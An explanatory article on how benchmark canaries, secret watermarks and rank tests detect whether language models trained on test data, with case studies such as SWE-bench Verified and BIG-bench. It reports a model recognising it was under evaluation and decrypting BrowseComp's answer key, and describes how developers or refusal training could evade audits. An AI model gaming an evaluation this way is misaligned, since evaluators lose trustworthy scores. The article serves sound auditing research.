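# Keeping evaluation canaries and provenance watermarks secret from model developers

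## What are canaries and provenance watermarks, and when must they be secret?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare language models. Its scores mean little if a model has already seen the answers, so some researchers plant a mark in the benchmark's text before releasing it and later test models for traces of it. The simplest mark is a canary, a unique string such as a long random number at the foot of a file. A watermark is a statistical pattern spread over many word choices, too faint for a reader to notice. A provenance watermark shows where a text came from, or that a model was trained on text from that source.

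The auditor is whoever plants the mark and later tests a model for it, such as a benchmark's author or a newspaper that suspects a model was trained on its archive. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, such as OpenAI for the GPT models. It holds the training data, the huge body of text (much of it scraped from the web) from which the model learns. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in that data. For example, the data is contaminated if a crawler copies in a web page with a physics question from the test and its answer, even if nobody at the developer ever looked at the page.

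Outsiders can rarely check how much a model's training data overlaps with test data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough public information to judge this overlap for only 9. Four had open training data and five had published overlap figures. They describe three ways test items enter a training corpus: crawlers collect published benchmarks, developers train on the public material used to build a benchmark, and developers may store the questions evaluators type into their systems.

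### A benchmark that leaked

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each of which asks a model to fix a real bug reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. For about a year and a half, scores on it were standard in model announcements. OpenAI then withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

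Contamination was one of OpenAI's two reasons. The other was faulty grading. Of 138 tasks that its reviewers audited, 59.4% had material problems in the tests or the task description. The first sign of contamination came from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that appeared in the project's release notes but not in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Because GPT-5 had been given the correct fix, a judge model checked whether it had revealed too much in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the task text for some tasks.

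Some of these examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 produced the right fix after a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, but a good programmer might guess most of that fix from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which is much less likely to be luck. Nobody can say how much less likely, because nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the comment would produce it. A random mark avoids this problem because the chance of guessing it can be calculated.

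### How a random mark becomes evidence

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces the canary string to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2018 and defines it as a unique sequence of characters placed in a dataset to test whether a model trained on it. If an auditor puts a randomly drawn 12-digit number in a benchmark file, a model that never saw the file has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing that number on a single try. Auditors seldom need the model to recite the canary, though. They can run a rank test, which compares the model's response to the canary with its responses to the other strings the auditor could have drawn, as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) recommends. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) likewise treats detection as a hypothesis test on a randomly drawn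 mark.

A watermark needs a key, a secret number that determines where the mark lies or what it looks like. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a school science test question as "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" For each token (a word or a piece of one), the key and the preceding tokens determined which half of the vocabulary, called the green list, the model would favour. In the rewritten question, 73% of the tokens were on the green list. The question looks ordinary, and a reader without the key can't tell which tokens are on the list.

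To judge such a count, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the mark had played no part. Suppose a longer text has 100 tokens, 73 of them green. Chance alone would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. For this kind of watermark, *From Models to Services* (2026) divides the excess over the expected count by the standard deviation, which here gives 23/5 = 4.6. The probability of getting 73 or more green tokens by chance is roughly two in a million. An auditor testing a model for contamination does the same calculation on the tokens that the model predicts.

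A p-value threshold limits how often an auditor falsely accuses models that did not train on the benchmark. The p-value is not an upper bound on the probability that a model did not train on the benchmark, as Sander and colleagues describe it. If an auditor tests a thousand models that never trained on the benchmark, about one of them will still have a p-value below 0.001.

### Marks for filtering and marks for catching

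A published canary is a string that helps developers keep a benchmark out of their training data. The benchmark's author puts the same string in every file and announces it, and developers discard any document that contains it. The best-known example is the string in BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. The string has to be public because developers can't filter for a string they don't know. In its lessons from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked for password protection for benchmark files and "strict adherence to canary strings" when developers filter their data.

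By contrast, an auditor who wants to catch training on the data needs a secret marker, because the test checks whether the model responds to something it could only have learned from the marked text. A published canary provides some evidence, since a model that recites it has probably been trained on a file containing it, or on a discussion of the string, which is one of the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues mention. But a model's failure to recite it provides little evidence either way, because a developer that knows the string also knows what the auditor will look for. A secret canary, which is a random string or answer that only the auditor can identify as the canary, avoids that problem, and so does a watermark with a secret key.

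An author can put both a published string and a secret mark in the same file. If the developer filters by the published string, this removes the whole document, including the secret mark, and a later test for the mark is correctly negative. The secret mark is useful when the filter failed or nobody ran one.

### The developer as an adversary

Watermarks are more familiar as a way to detect machine-written text. Someone trying to evade that kind of watermark typically has some watermarked text and perhaps a chatbot to query. A developer trying to evade an audit of its training data has much more access. It holds the corpus and can search it, count what appears in it and compare copies of the same document for as long as it likes. It also controls the model, so it decides how training proceeds and how much of the model's inner workings outsiders can see.

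An auditor usually tests a commercial model through an API that the developer runs. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that this exposes the prompts to the developer in plain text, and that they may end up in later training runs despite contracts and promises not to log queries. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says that evaluators cannot verify such promises, and reports that some benchmark creators therefore won't run their fully private questions through a developer's API. They keep a separate "semi-private" set for commercial models and accept that it may leak.

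The developer doesn't have the key, which the auditor draws at random. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) prove that their scheme keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen level, whatever the model's design or training procedure, as long as the outputs of a model that did not train on the marked data are independent of the key. An honest developer therefore doesn't have to take the auditor's statistics on trust, provided that the auditor drew the key at random. A leak can break the independence condition, because once other people know the key, a model's outputs can depend on it for reasons unrelated to the marked data. The outputs can also fail to show a dependence that training would otherwise have left.

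How much of this matters depends on the developer's conduct. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of model provider. Proactive providers take sufficient measures to keep benchmarks out of their data. Honest-but-negligent providers don't contaminate their data on purpose but do too little to prevent it. The other two types deliberately train on test items to raise their scores, one openly and the other while trying to hide it.

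A published canary mainly helps proactive developers. Almost any mark, even a published one, works against negligence or open contamination, because nobody is trying to find and defeat it. Secrecy is worth the effort against evasive developers, but an auditor can't tell from outside which type of developer it is dealing with.

In early 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues thought that most providers were probably negligent, since most said nothing about active decontamination. This has changed somewhat. The published accounts of Claude Opus 4.5 and of Olmo 3, a model with open training data, both describe decontamination pipelines. Such pipelines can still miss contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, verbatim in one of Olmo 3's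 training sets, although the Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was open.

### What the auditor can see

Auditors also face limits, called access levels. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the text that a model writes. Huang and colleagues give Claude as an example of a closed model that exposes neither its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) nor its next-token predictions. At the middle level, the auditor also sees the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, which some APIs return in part. At the highest level, the auditor has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can download for an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3. Dekoninck and colleagues add access to the training data, but usually only the developer has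 that.

The difference can decide whether a test works. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, on 1,000 questions from the MMLU benchmark that carried a green-list watermark. When they scored the model's next-token predictions on the marked questions, a method called reading mode, the median p-value was about 8 in a billion. When they scored only text that the model wrote freely, it was 0.36, which is no evidence that the model had trained on the marked questions. Their own watermark, built for text-only access, gave a p-value of about 1 in 10,000 on the same model and benchmark.

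For a closed model, then, the more sensitive test needs the developer's cooperation. Sander and colleagues suggest that the developer run reading mode itself so that it doesn't have to share the weights. But then the party under suspicion would be running a test that uses the key.

### Who holds the key

When a benchmark author marks questions before release, the author holds the key and no developer has access to it. The same is true when a writer or publisher marks documents, the case Wei and colleagues had in mind.

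Watermarks that developers put into their own models' output are different. Google has deployed one called SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Meta researchers have proposed another in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). *From Models to Services* observes that providers themselves implement all of these provenance mechanisms. The watermark in Gemini's answers therefore isn't secret from Google and can't serve as a hidden test of Google's own training. An auditor who asked a commercial chatbot to rewrite a benchmark might get text that carries the chatbot developer's watermark and have no key to detect it.

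TextSeal's watermark may well be secret from rival developers. A pseudorandom function steers the choice of each word, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. If another company trains a model on the watermarked answers, the new model picks up a trace of the watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 7B on instructions and answers from a second Llama model. With access to the weights, they detected the trace at a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Watermark Basins* (2026) builds on the same effect, a trace specific to the key, to look for models trained on another model's output without permission. In this case, one developer is the auditor and its competitor is the developer being tested.

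### What a mark can't show

Even a perfectly hidden mark addresses only part of the contamination problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types by the remedy that fails against each.

| Type | What reaches the model | Can a mark in the benchmark reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in any form | Yes, if the copy keeps enough of the marked text |
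| Derivative | The source from which the author wrote the item | No |
| Temporal | The later outcome that the item asks about | No |
| Distributional | Many other problems built on the same pattern | No |
| Acquired | The answer, found while the test is running | No |

The last column is an inference from their definitions, but a fairly safe one, because a model can only pick up a mark from text that carries it. Their example of derivative contamination is a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. The benchmark never leaks, but the reports are on the web and the model has trained on them. In the temporal case, the model has to predict which gene causes a disease, after training on text that announces the discovery.

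SWE-bench Verified belongs at least partly in the derivative row. Its bug reports and fixes are in public repositories that many developers train on, so a model could learn a fix without training on the benchmark's own files. A secret canary in those files would have helped show whether a model had trained on them, but it would not have revealed training on the repositories.

Distributional contamination may be the largest gap in what these marks can detect. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach the model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. A language model made most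 of these judgments, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and consider the figures lower bounds. When they fine-tuned models on synthetic duplicates at roughly the natural rate, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions whose duplicates the models had not seen. A similar exercise that somebody wrote independently doesn't carry the auditor's mark, so a test for the mark won't detect it, however much it raises the score.

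Acquired contamination happens after training, when a model with web or file access looks up the answer during the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes detecting this with a different kind of canary, random values hidden in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to open. If a model reproduces one, it has accessed something it shouldn't have, and the evaluator should distrust its score. These values never need to enter a training corpus, so controlling the corpus doesn't help the developer find them.

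## What have published canary strings achieved?

In 2022 the researchers behind BIG-bench put a unique hexadecimal string into the benchmark's task files, and they wanted people who discussed the benchmark to include it too. Many people suspected at the time that language models were memorising test questions rather than learning anything general, and it was hard to tell which. If developers removed everything containing the string from their training data, the scores would mean more. Alice Blair's *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* tells this history and concludes that it's unclear whether the strings have worked.

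The filter takes little effort to run, and the developer doesn't need a copy of the benchmark. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a report released with the model in 2025), Anthropic describes a slightly stricter version that sometimes also drops documents associated with a marked one. This should help when only some files in a repository carry the string.

A string invented for a small benchmark has little chance of getting onto any developer's filter list. Many benchmarks therefore use BIG-bench's whole string with some extra characters added, so a filter that looks for the original also catches the new benchmark, even if the developer has never heard of it. However, a shared string can't identify the source of a leak. If a model reproduces the common part, that text could have come from BIG-bench, any of the benchmarks that copied it, or a blog post about one of them.

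It's hard to say how much published canary strings have helped, because when a filter works, it removes a document from a private corpus and outsiders don't find out. Failures are easier to find because anyone can ask a model for the string.

### Models that recite the BIG-bench string

The BIG-bench string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model that produces it hasn't guessed it. The main risk in testing for the string is web search, because a chatbot with a search tool can look it up, and its output is then no evidence about its training.

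The first widely discussed cases date from 2024. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short jmason.ie blog post about someone else's experiments, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base (GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant) both reproduced the canary string. The experimenter also tested GPT-4-base on 19 BIG-bench tasks. It perfectly recalled large, non-trivial portions of the code for four of them, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a well-known set of visual puzzles. This is much better evidence of contamination than the string, since the recalled text comes from the benchmark itself.

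Blair adds Claude 3 Opus to the older cases and names two newer ones, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she reports that Gemini reliably outputs the string and encourages readers to repeat her experiments, most of which she calls very easy to replicate. Her later post lists Claude Opus 4.5 without describing how anyone tested it, so that case deserves a bit more caution. The list includes no models released in 2026, so how they behave remains an open question.

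At least two large developers, Google and Anthropic, were still training on documents containing the BIG-bench canary string more than three years after BIG-bench introduced it. The two cases have different implications because the companies filter their data differently.

### Filtering by string or by question

Dave Orr, who works on AI at Google, confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. It searches for the text of the benchmark questions instead. Blair objected that this is weaker. She gave examples of material that Google would probably want to remove but can't cheaply find without the string:

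- benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude
- blog posts with transcripts of a model working through benchmark problems
- a discussion between ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds

Orr replied that Google's filter is stronger than a canary filter. He said it searches for the question itself, so it would catch the transcripts and the hummingbird discussion whether or not they contained a canary string, and that this is the whole reason Google filters this way. He called the filter imperfect but pretty good, and made no claims about models other than Gemini.

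Orr seems to be right about the hummingbird question, at least if the ornithologists quote it. People who copy a question into a forum rarely copy the canary too. But if they paraphrase the question, a text search may miss it, and then a string at the bottom of the page would be useful. Blair's first example also holds despite Orr's reply, because Google can only search for questions it has, while a filter on the BIG-bench string can remove a benchmark that nobody at Google has heard of.

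Developers can use both filters. Orr wrote that he would if it were up to him, and so would Zvi Mowshowitz. In his review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Mowshowitz suggests dropping any document with the string because it could contain something relevant to an evaluation even if it isn't a copy of one. This would remove some discussion of benchmarks, which seems a small loss from a whole web crawl.

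Anthropic used both text matching and canary strings to filter the training data for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches. For longer tests, it split the text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of them with an evaluation. It also filtered on two canaries, BIG-bench's and one from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has worked on evaluating models. Staff then searched the training data by hand for pieces of the benchmarks.

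Some test material still got through the filters. Anthropic's example is a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, which asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Claude made a small mistake and arrived at 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but Claude gave their sum as 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, investigated, and found that rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all passed through the filters.

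None of these texts has to carry a canary. A student who posts a solution online has no reason to add one, and a model's answer doesn't come with one. Anthropic suggests that authors attach canaries to their evaluations and that people who run the evaluations attach them to the model's responses. That would help with transcripts from careful researchers, but not with solutions posted by students.

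### What a recited string shows

A recitation shows only that some document with the string reached the model, and that document may have been a post about benchmarks.

Gemini's recitation of the string is almost no evidence that Google trained on benchmark questions. Google doesn't remove documents for containing the string, so Gemini would probably have seen it whether or not the filter on questions worked. Blair's first post inferred from the recitation that Google had likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That guess was reasonable before Orr explained the filter, but it's weaker now.

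The same behaviour is more surprising in an Anthropic model, because the company reports that it dropped documents containing this exact string. If Claude Opus 4.5 does recite it, at least one copy got past the filter. Blair calls the case mysterious and declines to speculate. According to the system card, unusual formatting let some evaluation documents through, and a string that a web page had broken across two lines might get past the filter in the same way.

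A published canary is thus a decent check on a developer's claim to filter out documents that contain it, but a poor check on whether a benchmark score is inflated. For that, an auditor would learn more by prompting the model for the test items, as the experimenter with GPT-4-base did.

### Why silence proves little

A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may never have been trained on it, or may have been trained on it too rarely to memorise it. It may also have learned to refuse to reproduce the string, and an auditor who sees only the model's text will have trouble telling whether the model memorised it.

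Feng and Stiller (2026) describe a set of tests called CanaryBench in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They invented 16-character secrets, each tied to a fictitious project, and fine-tuned open-weight models to learn them. Then they trained the same models to refuse requests for the secrets. Unlike an auditor of a commercial model, who never has this certainty, they knew that the secrets had been put into the models' training.

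In one experiment, an automated search kept rewriting its prompts, favouring those whose answers came closest to the secret. On average, 82% of the secrets remained unrecovered after 16 queries and 51% after 256, the limit for each secret. An auditor who stopped early would have cleared many models from which further queries recovered the secret.

In the second, more exact experiment, Feng and Stiller wrote a fixed set of 4,096 prompts for each project and ran all of them on 48 combinations of a secret and a model. In 30 of the 48, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. They then calculated that an auditor who ran only 256 of the prompts, picked at random, would on average miss the leak in 41% of those 30 cases, or about 12 of them.

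This is because many of the models leaked on very few prompts. The auditor tries one prompt in 16, so if *w* of the 4,096 prompts leak, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (15/16)^*w*, which is 94% for one leaking prompt and 64% for seven. Thirteen of the 30 cases had seven or fewer leaking prompts. To have a 95% chance of catching a model with a single leaking prompt, the auditor would need to run 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts.

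Even the full set of 4,096 prompts didn't always show whether a model could reveal its secret. One model never output the secret when the researchers sent the prompts one at a time, but did so once when they sent them in groups of eight. The automated search also extracted the secret from this model using different wording. An auditor who works through a developer's API usually can't control how the developer groups requests.

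These results come from small and mid-sized Qwen3 models that the researchers had trained to refuse, so they aren't evidence that any company has done this with the BIG-bench string. Feng and Stiller also didn't check whether the 18 models that never leaked their secrets still retained them, so some may have lost them through forgetting. But an outside auditor would face the same ambiguity with less information and probably fewer queries. Access to token probabilities would help by allowing the auditor to run a rank test, though this test works much better with a secret canary than with a widely copied string.

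### A public token on private questions

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) try to get more use from a published canary in *AgentFairBench*, a newer benchmark that tests whether language models treat people differently depending on their names. A model reads synthetic profiles of job applicants, borrowers or patients, which are identical except for a name that suggests race and gender, and decides what to do with each. The benchmark has 48 public profiles and 36 private ones.

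Their canary is a 28-character token. It is printed in the public code repository and attached to every private profile. The public profiles don't carry it, because the researchers use them as clean text for measuring false alarms. When somebody submits results to the leaderboard, a program looks for the token in two steps. It first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. Then it looks for near copies, in case a model has memorised the token imperfectly. It slides a 28-character window along the text and computes

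similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / 28

where an edit is an inserted, deleted or changed character. A similarity of 0.85 or more raises a flag, which works out to four edits or fewer.

Most canary schemes never define what counts as a match, so this one is more careful than most. Morla and colleagues also ran the detector on 528 strings from models whose prompts had never contained the token. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308, far below the threshold. If the strings were independent, zero flags in 528 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6% per string, though the wide gap between the highest similarity and the threshold suggests that the true rate on ordinary text is lower.

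Their other error estimate is too optimistic. They put the probability of the token appearing by chance at a given position at about 2 in 10³⁴, assuming that all 28 characters are random. But only the last six, which are hexadecimal digits, are hard to guess. The first 22 are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that has encountered the benchmark's name and other canaries could make up a plausible canary when asked. It would then need only two of the six digits in the right place to come within four edits, which happens about one time in 20. The 528 control strings couldn't have revealed this because they were profiles, titles and judgments about names, and nobody had asked for a canary.

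The benchmark's format, rather than the detector's accuracy, makes such a false alarm unlikely in practice. The format has no free-text field. The model returns a yes-or-no decision, a score and, in one condition, whether it requests more information, so even a model that had memorised the token perfectly would have almost nowhere to write it.

Morla and colleagues argue that if a model recites the token although its developer never had access to the private profiles, this would indicate that the profiles had leaked. In their appendix, they narrow the claim to developers who never had access to the public repository either. The narrower claim is logically sound, but it's hard to think of a developer it applies to, because any crawler can reach the repository on GitHub and the token is also printed in the paper.

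A match would add little evidence of a leak. Suppose that a model trained on the public repository recites the token 30% of the time, and that a model trained on both the repository and the leaked profiles recites it 40% of the time, because it has seen more copies. An auditor who initially put the probability of a leak at 5% should raise it to about 6.6% after seeing a recitation. If the private profiles had carried a separate, unpublished token, a model's recitation of that token would be close to proof that the private material had leaked.

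Elsewhere, Morla and colleagues call the token a tripwire rather than a contamination test, and they point out that a model could train on paraphrased profiles that never carried it. The private split would be easy to fix, since the researchers already keep its profiles private and could keep a second token with them.

### Encrypted answers and a public key

Some authors don't rely on developers to filter, so they also encrypt the benchmark's answers. One example is BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions that take a lot of web searching to answer. The limits of this protection became clear in March 2026. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being evaluated, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers on its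 own.

Anthropic corrected the scores in the changelog of the model's system card. In the setup where several copies of the model work together, an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked sources blocked, and the model still got eight of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent setup, the new check flagged three solutions that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked them as wrong, and that score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

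These counts don't separate decryption from other unintended solutions, such as finding an answer that somebody had posted online, so they are an upper limit on how often decryption made a difference among the newly flagged cases. Either way, the effect on the scores was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Neither the OECD's summary nor Anthropic's corrections establish whether BrowseComp's published canary string was the key for decrypting its answers. The question is not very important, because any researcher is supposed to be able to download BrowseComp and grade models with it, so whatever decrypts the answers has to be public too. A developer can get it as easily as anyone else, and so can a model with web access and the ability to run code.

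Encrypting a benchmark still helps prevent accidental training on the answers, even when the key is published. A crawler that copies the files picks up scrambled text, and a model trained on that text doesn't learn the answers, even if the developer has never heard of the benchmark and filters nothing. For this purpose, encryption is arguably better than a canary string, which works only if the developer looks for it. But a published key lets anyone who wants to read the answers do so. To prevent that, the benchmark's author has to keep the key or the answers off the public web, and then run the test for everyone who wants a score.

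## How does a secret canary show that a model was trained on a document?

Suppose a newspaper published an article without a canary and now suspects that a developer trained a model on it. The newspaper can still measure how well the model predicts the article, usually by computing the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so an unusually low loss is a reason for suspicion. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference.

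A weather report full of stock phrases has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on it, so a low loss alone doesn't show that a document was in the training data. The newspaper would also need to know what the loss would have been if the developer had left the article out, and it can't find that out. With a secret canary, the auditor doesn't need to know this, because it knows which other strings it could have planted and can compare the model's loss on the canary with its loss on those strings.

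### Why tests without a planted mark are weak

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that the first membership inference tests for language models had misleadingly good results. The unseen texts in the evaluations came from a different distribution than the training texts, so a test could score well by telling old articles from new ones.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that two standard tests did about as well as guessing when that difference was gone. On a cleaned split of the training data for OLMo 7B, an open model, their AUCs were 0.505 and 0.504. The AUC is the probability that a test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text, so guessing would give 0.5.

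Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests wouldn't fully solve the problem. To convince a third party, such as a judge, the accuser has to show a low false-positive rate, which is the probability of accusing a model that did not train on the text. Measuring that rate directly requires retraining the model many times without the text, and an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the money to do that.

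Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, and Zhang, Das and colleagues find a fault in each:

- Articles from after the model's cutoff date are certainly unseen, but they mention events the model knows nothing about, so their loss is higher anyway.
- Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike. But this only works for texts from a short period, and the developer may have last crawled that source a year earlier, in which case none of them were in the training data.
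- Unpublished drafts of the same article are unseen too, but the final version is usually more polished than the drafts.

Even a perfectly matched comparison set can mislead. Suppose half of all training runs without the article would still produce a model with a low loss on it, while the comparison articles always have a high loss. The false positive rate estimated from the comparison articles would be zero, but the actual rate for this article would be 50%.

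In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then made a comparison that an outsider can't, between this model and the official one, which was trained from the same seed on otherwise identical data without the inserted documents. Inserting the documents had a clear average effect, and 89% of it remained after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. But the effect varied so much between documents that it was still hard to tell whether the model had been trained on any single one.

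#### How often the tests are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods pool weak signals from many texts, which should make them more reliable than a test on one document. But only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures.

The best of the three was the method from *LLM Dataset Inference*, with 105 correct outcomes out of 144. It compares the suspect texts with texts that the auditor knows the model has not seen. When both sets of texts came from the same source, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. The method is harder to apply to benchmarks. Many have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring, and the obvious comparison is between the two. OLMo 2's developers had not used the training splits of MMLU or DROP,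 a reading benchmark, but the method flagged both training splits in all three sizes of the model, so all six results were false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty or style.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses a language model to write the unseen texts, got 25 of 47 right. On OLMo 2 alone it got 13 of 15, one more than a rule that always returned "not trained" would have got. The third method, CoDeC, checks whether other examples from a dataset make the model's predictions worse, which tends to happen when the model has already been trained on that dataset. It got 71 of 144 right and gave the training and test splits of the same dataset nearly the same score.

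Newer tests may be better. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) provides public code for a black-box test that auditors can run on their own datasets. But a test that rarely raises false alarms on known datasets may raise more on a new benchmark whose text differs from them. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that auditors need a suitable set of unseen texts before they treat a difference as evidence of training.

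### The rank test, step by step

With a planted canary, the auditor can create the comparison set before the developer collects any data:

1. The auditor generates *N* random strings in the same format.
2. It draws one of them at random, keeps the choice secret and puts that string in the document before publishing it.
3. Once the model is out, the auditor measures the model's loss on all *N* strings.
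4. It sorts the strings from lowest to highest loss. The position of the planted string is its rank, and the p-value is rank/*N*.

If the model never trained on the canary, its losses on the *N* strings are independent of the auditor's draw. The planted string is then equally likely to be any of the *N*, so the probability that it is among the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang, Das and colleagues give this proof, which holds for any architecture and any training data. The bound holds even if a training run happens to produce a model with an unusually low loss on one of the strings, because the auditor had only a 1 in *N* chance of planting that string.

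The idea of ranking a canary against its alternatives comes from *The Secret Sharer*, a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues. They planted invented secrets, such as a credit card number, and expressed the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ rank

Exposure is the p-value, rank/*N*, on a logarithmic scale: exposure = −log₂(rank/*N*). Suppose an auditor generates 1,024 strings and the planted one has the lowest loss. Its exposure is 10 bits, and p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If it came eighth, the exposure would be 7 bits and p about 0.008. If it came 512th, the exposure would be 1 bit and p would be 0.5, which is no evidence that the model was trained on the string.

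With *N* candidates, the p-value is at least 1/*N*, so an auditor who wants strong evidence needs many candidates. A nine-digit canary has a billion, but measuring a billion losses takes a lot of compute. The auditor can instead rank the canary against a random sample of the alternatives. With 999 sampled alternatives, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000.

### What makes the p-value valid

The auditor has to draw the canary at random. Someone who makes up a nine-digit number might choose 123-456-789, which is more probable than most alternatives under almost any language model. That number could rank first out of a billion even in a model that never saw the document, and the calculation would then wrongly give a p-value of one in a billion.

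The canary also mustn't influence anything else in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" equally likely, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The resulting model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages that use his name.

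*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary documents, where a suspicious score may come from near-copies rather than the document itself. A meaningless string avoids most of this problem because nobody has a reason to discuss it. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. But another site may still copy the page, canary included. The test would then correctly show that the model trained on the string, but not which copy the developer used. Which copy it was hardly matters when testing for contamination, but it might matter in a copyright case.

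Finally, the auditor must choose the canary and the scoring rule before seeing the model. Otherwise it could look for the string with the lowest loss and claim to have planted that one. It could also try 20 scoring rules and report only the best result, which can make the false-positive rate up to 20 times the stated one. A developer has good reason to worry about this, since the auditor may be suing it. The auditor can publish a commitment in advance to show that it didn't pick the canary afterwards.

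Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, whose random key serves the same purpose as the canary. The other, extraction, needs no planted mark. The auditor instead gets the model to reproduce a long passage. If the auditor tries *P* prompts and there are *U* equally plausible continuations, a model that never saw the passage will reproduce it with a probability of at most about *P*/*U*. *U* must be huge for two or three sentences of news, but nobody can count it, and real continuations aren't equally plausible, so this bound is much less exact than the one for a canary.

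### How many copies does a model need to see?

A valid test can still miss a canary that the model hardly learned. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how often a canary must be repeated for a test to detect it in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. The term "copyright trap" comes from mapmakers, who used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists.

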